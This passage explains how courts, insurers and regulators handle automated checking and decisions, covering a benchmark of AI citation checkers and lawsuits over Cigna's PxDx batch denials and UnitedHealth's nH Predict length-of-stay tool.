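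Several courts now try to return the work of checking citations to the filer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new state court rule that requires filings to include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer can sign this without checking, but a false verification would make a later claim of innocent error harder to believe.

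### Software that checks citations

If AI could check citations reliably, it would reduce the burden on everyone. Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,300 short passages. Most came from appeal briefs written before 2022, and the researchers planted errors in half of those. They changed citations to point to the wrong case or to no case, altered page numbers and quotations, and misstated what courts had decided.

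Two measures describe how well a checker does. Recall (R) is the share of the real errors that it flags. Precision (P) is the share of its flags that are real errors. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-5, working step by step with access to a legal database and web search, had a recall of 84.4% and an F1 score of 55.0%. Rearranging the formula gives its precision:

P = (F1 × R) / (2R − F1) = (0.550 × 0.844) / (1.688 − 0.550) = 41%

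The researchers report a precision of 40.8%, so nearly six in ten of its flags were false alarms.

GPT-5 found the most errors but did not have the best F1 score. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 68.8% running Opus 4.8. The table shows how each would handle 100 errors.

| System | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84 | 16 | about 122 | 41% |
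| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63 | 37 | about 20 | 76% |

About a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error, far more than in a normal brief, so most flags in practice would be false. If each checker flagged correct citations as often as it did in the test, GPT-5 would raise about 12 false alarms on a flawless brief with thirty citations, and Claude Code about two. At ten minutes per citation, a lawyer would spend two hours checking GPT-5's flags or twenty minutes checking Claude Code's, compared with five hours checking the whole brief.

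A citation checker saves time only if the lawyer doesn't read the citations it leaves unflagged, which means accepting the errors it missed. California's new statute prohibits this for court papers. Elsewhere, a checker is probably most useful as an extra step before filing. GPT-5 found more than ten typing errors that human lawyers had left in the original briefs.

Some of the weakness comes from the data rather than the models. Many page numbers are available only in commercial databases, and GPT-5 caught 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. It also wrongly flagged a quarter of the genuine citations that were missing from the free database it used. A checker built into a commercial database should do better on both.

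Length is another problem, because the passages typically had two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per passage and ran out of its 30 permitted steps on 29.5% of them, which explains more than a third of the errors it missed in the three categories the researchers examined closely. Newer models have probably improved on these scores, but the time a lawyer spends on false alarms will still depend on precision at realistic error rates, which this test did not measure.

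### Cigna's batch denials

A judge can look up a case that a lawyer cited without checking, but an insurer's doctor who signs a wrongful refusal to pay may never hear about it again unless the patient appeals.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Cigna had drawn up a list of tests and treatments that it accepted for each illness. Software picked out claims that did not match, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

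At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 75 doctors for the two months. Alan Muney, the executive who designed the system, said that manual review would require hiring many more medical directors and would not be efficient.

Former executives told ProPublica that handling a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list of tests it denied with little review. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. A review costing a few hundred dollars would have wiped out that saving, so the denials were profitable only because nobody spent much time on them.

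Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. The patient bore the repair cost L in the formula for net time saved, and Cigna's accounts did not include it when people paid the bill without complaint.

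*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent on cases and warned one of them, Debby Day, to work faster or risk losing her job. She had been catching mistakes in files that nurses had prepared, such as the wrong body part or disease. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the error, which prevented an almost certain denial. Her files came from people rather than from PxDx, but her corrections show that this kind of review can find serious errors if the reviewer has time to read.

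#### The lawsuit and Cigna's reply

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The company argued that doctors made the decisions, because a medical director signed each denial. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plan's promise of a decision by a medical director could not mean that an algorithm decides "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that a doctor spending 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

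At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the reviews took 1.2 seconds. He also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, and removed three of the six patients from the remaining claims because the plaintiffs didn't answer Cigna's evidence that it had not used PxDx on those three.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and that PxDx sped up payment of valid claims. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The company told ProPublica that the reviews happened after treatment and so did not deny anyone care.

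Cigna's account of what doctors looked at doesn't include the patient's medical record. A good, simple rule for billing codes may not require the record, and reading the same code 300,000 times would add little. But van Terheyden's claim needed someone to look at his case, since Cigna had refused to cover a test for a deficiency on the ground that nobody had yet documented it.

The case is still open. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to let them represent 3 million Cigna members. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. Cigna told Healthcare Dive that it was a baseless "copycat suit".

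### UnitedHealth's predicted length of stay

A lawsuit filed against UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023 concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need by comparing them with about six million other patients. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of care, and his family paid for nearly a year more, until he died.

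*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's prediction, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the report is accurate, a supervisor who disagreed with the tool by one day would have missed the target, however carefully she had examined the patient.

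UnitedHealth says the lawsuit rests on a "faulty premise" because the company does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. The court has not yet ruled on that. Federal law barred several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but their contract claims survive because UnitedHealth's documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions.

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about how its nH Predict tool works, how its internal AI board oversaw the tool, and how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, but not the source code (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for the care at issue more than doubled after it began using nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests that the tool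 contributed, but the company also changed who managed the claims, so the tool may not explain all of the rise.

In August, UnitedHealth was trying to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, according to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026). Neither company has lost at trial.

#### The "90% error rate"

The complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, which news coverage often calls a 90% error rate. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials would not have been tested on appeal, so judging from the appeals alone, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 180 to 99,980.

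Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate is probably below 90%. It could still be high, because the very old and very ill may be the least able to appeal. Having independent doctors review a random sample of denials with the full medical records would give a much better estimate than either side's appeal figures.

### Laws that require a clinician

When the PxDx story appeared, California already required a clinician to make any denial based on medical necessity. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, applies this rule to AI. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A clinician must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Insurers also may not let a tool base its conclusions solely on data about groups of patients, as the plaintiffs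 say nH Predict does.

The duty to consider the patient's history is the important part, because a doctor who never opens the file would have a hard time arguing that she had considered that history. Under the older wording, an insurer could argue that a signature was a decision.

Other states have similar rules. A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgment. Connecticut requires insurers to make a "reasonable investigation based on all available information", according to Healthcare Dive. Maryland requires doctors to be objective and flexible, and its insurance regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who rubber-stamped a program's output would find it difficult to comply.

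None of these laws sets a minimum time for review, limits how many cases a doctor may handle in a day, or forbids speed targets. California sets deadlines for insurers' decisions, which protect patients from delay but push reviewers to work faster. State laws also don't cover every patient, because federal law largely overrides them for employers that fund their own health plans and for the private Medicare plans in the UnitedHealth case.

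A fixed minimum review time would be crude, because five minutes is too long for a duplicate bill and too short for a month of intensive care, and a doctor could leave the file open on the screen without reading it. But insurers already record how long reviewers take, so a regulator could ask for those figures and compare them with the length of the files. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a ten-page record, for example, could not have read it. A regulator could also slip claims that clearly deserve payment into each doctor's queue and count how many the doctor denies.
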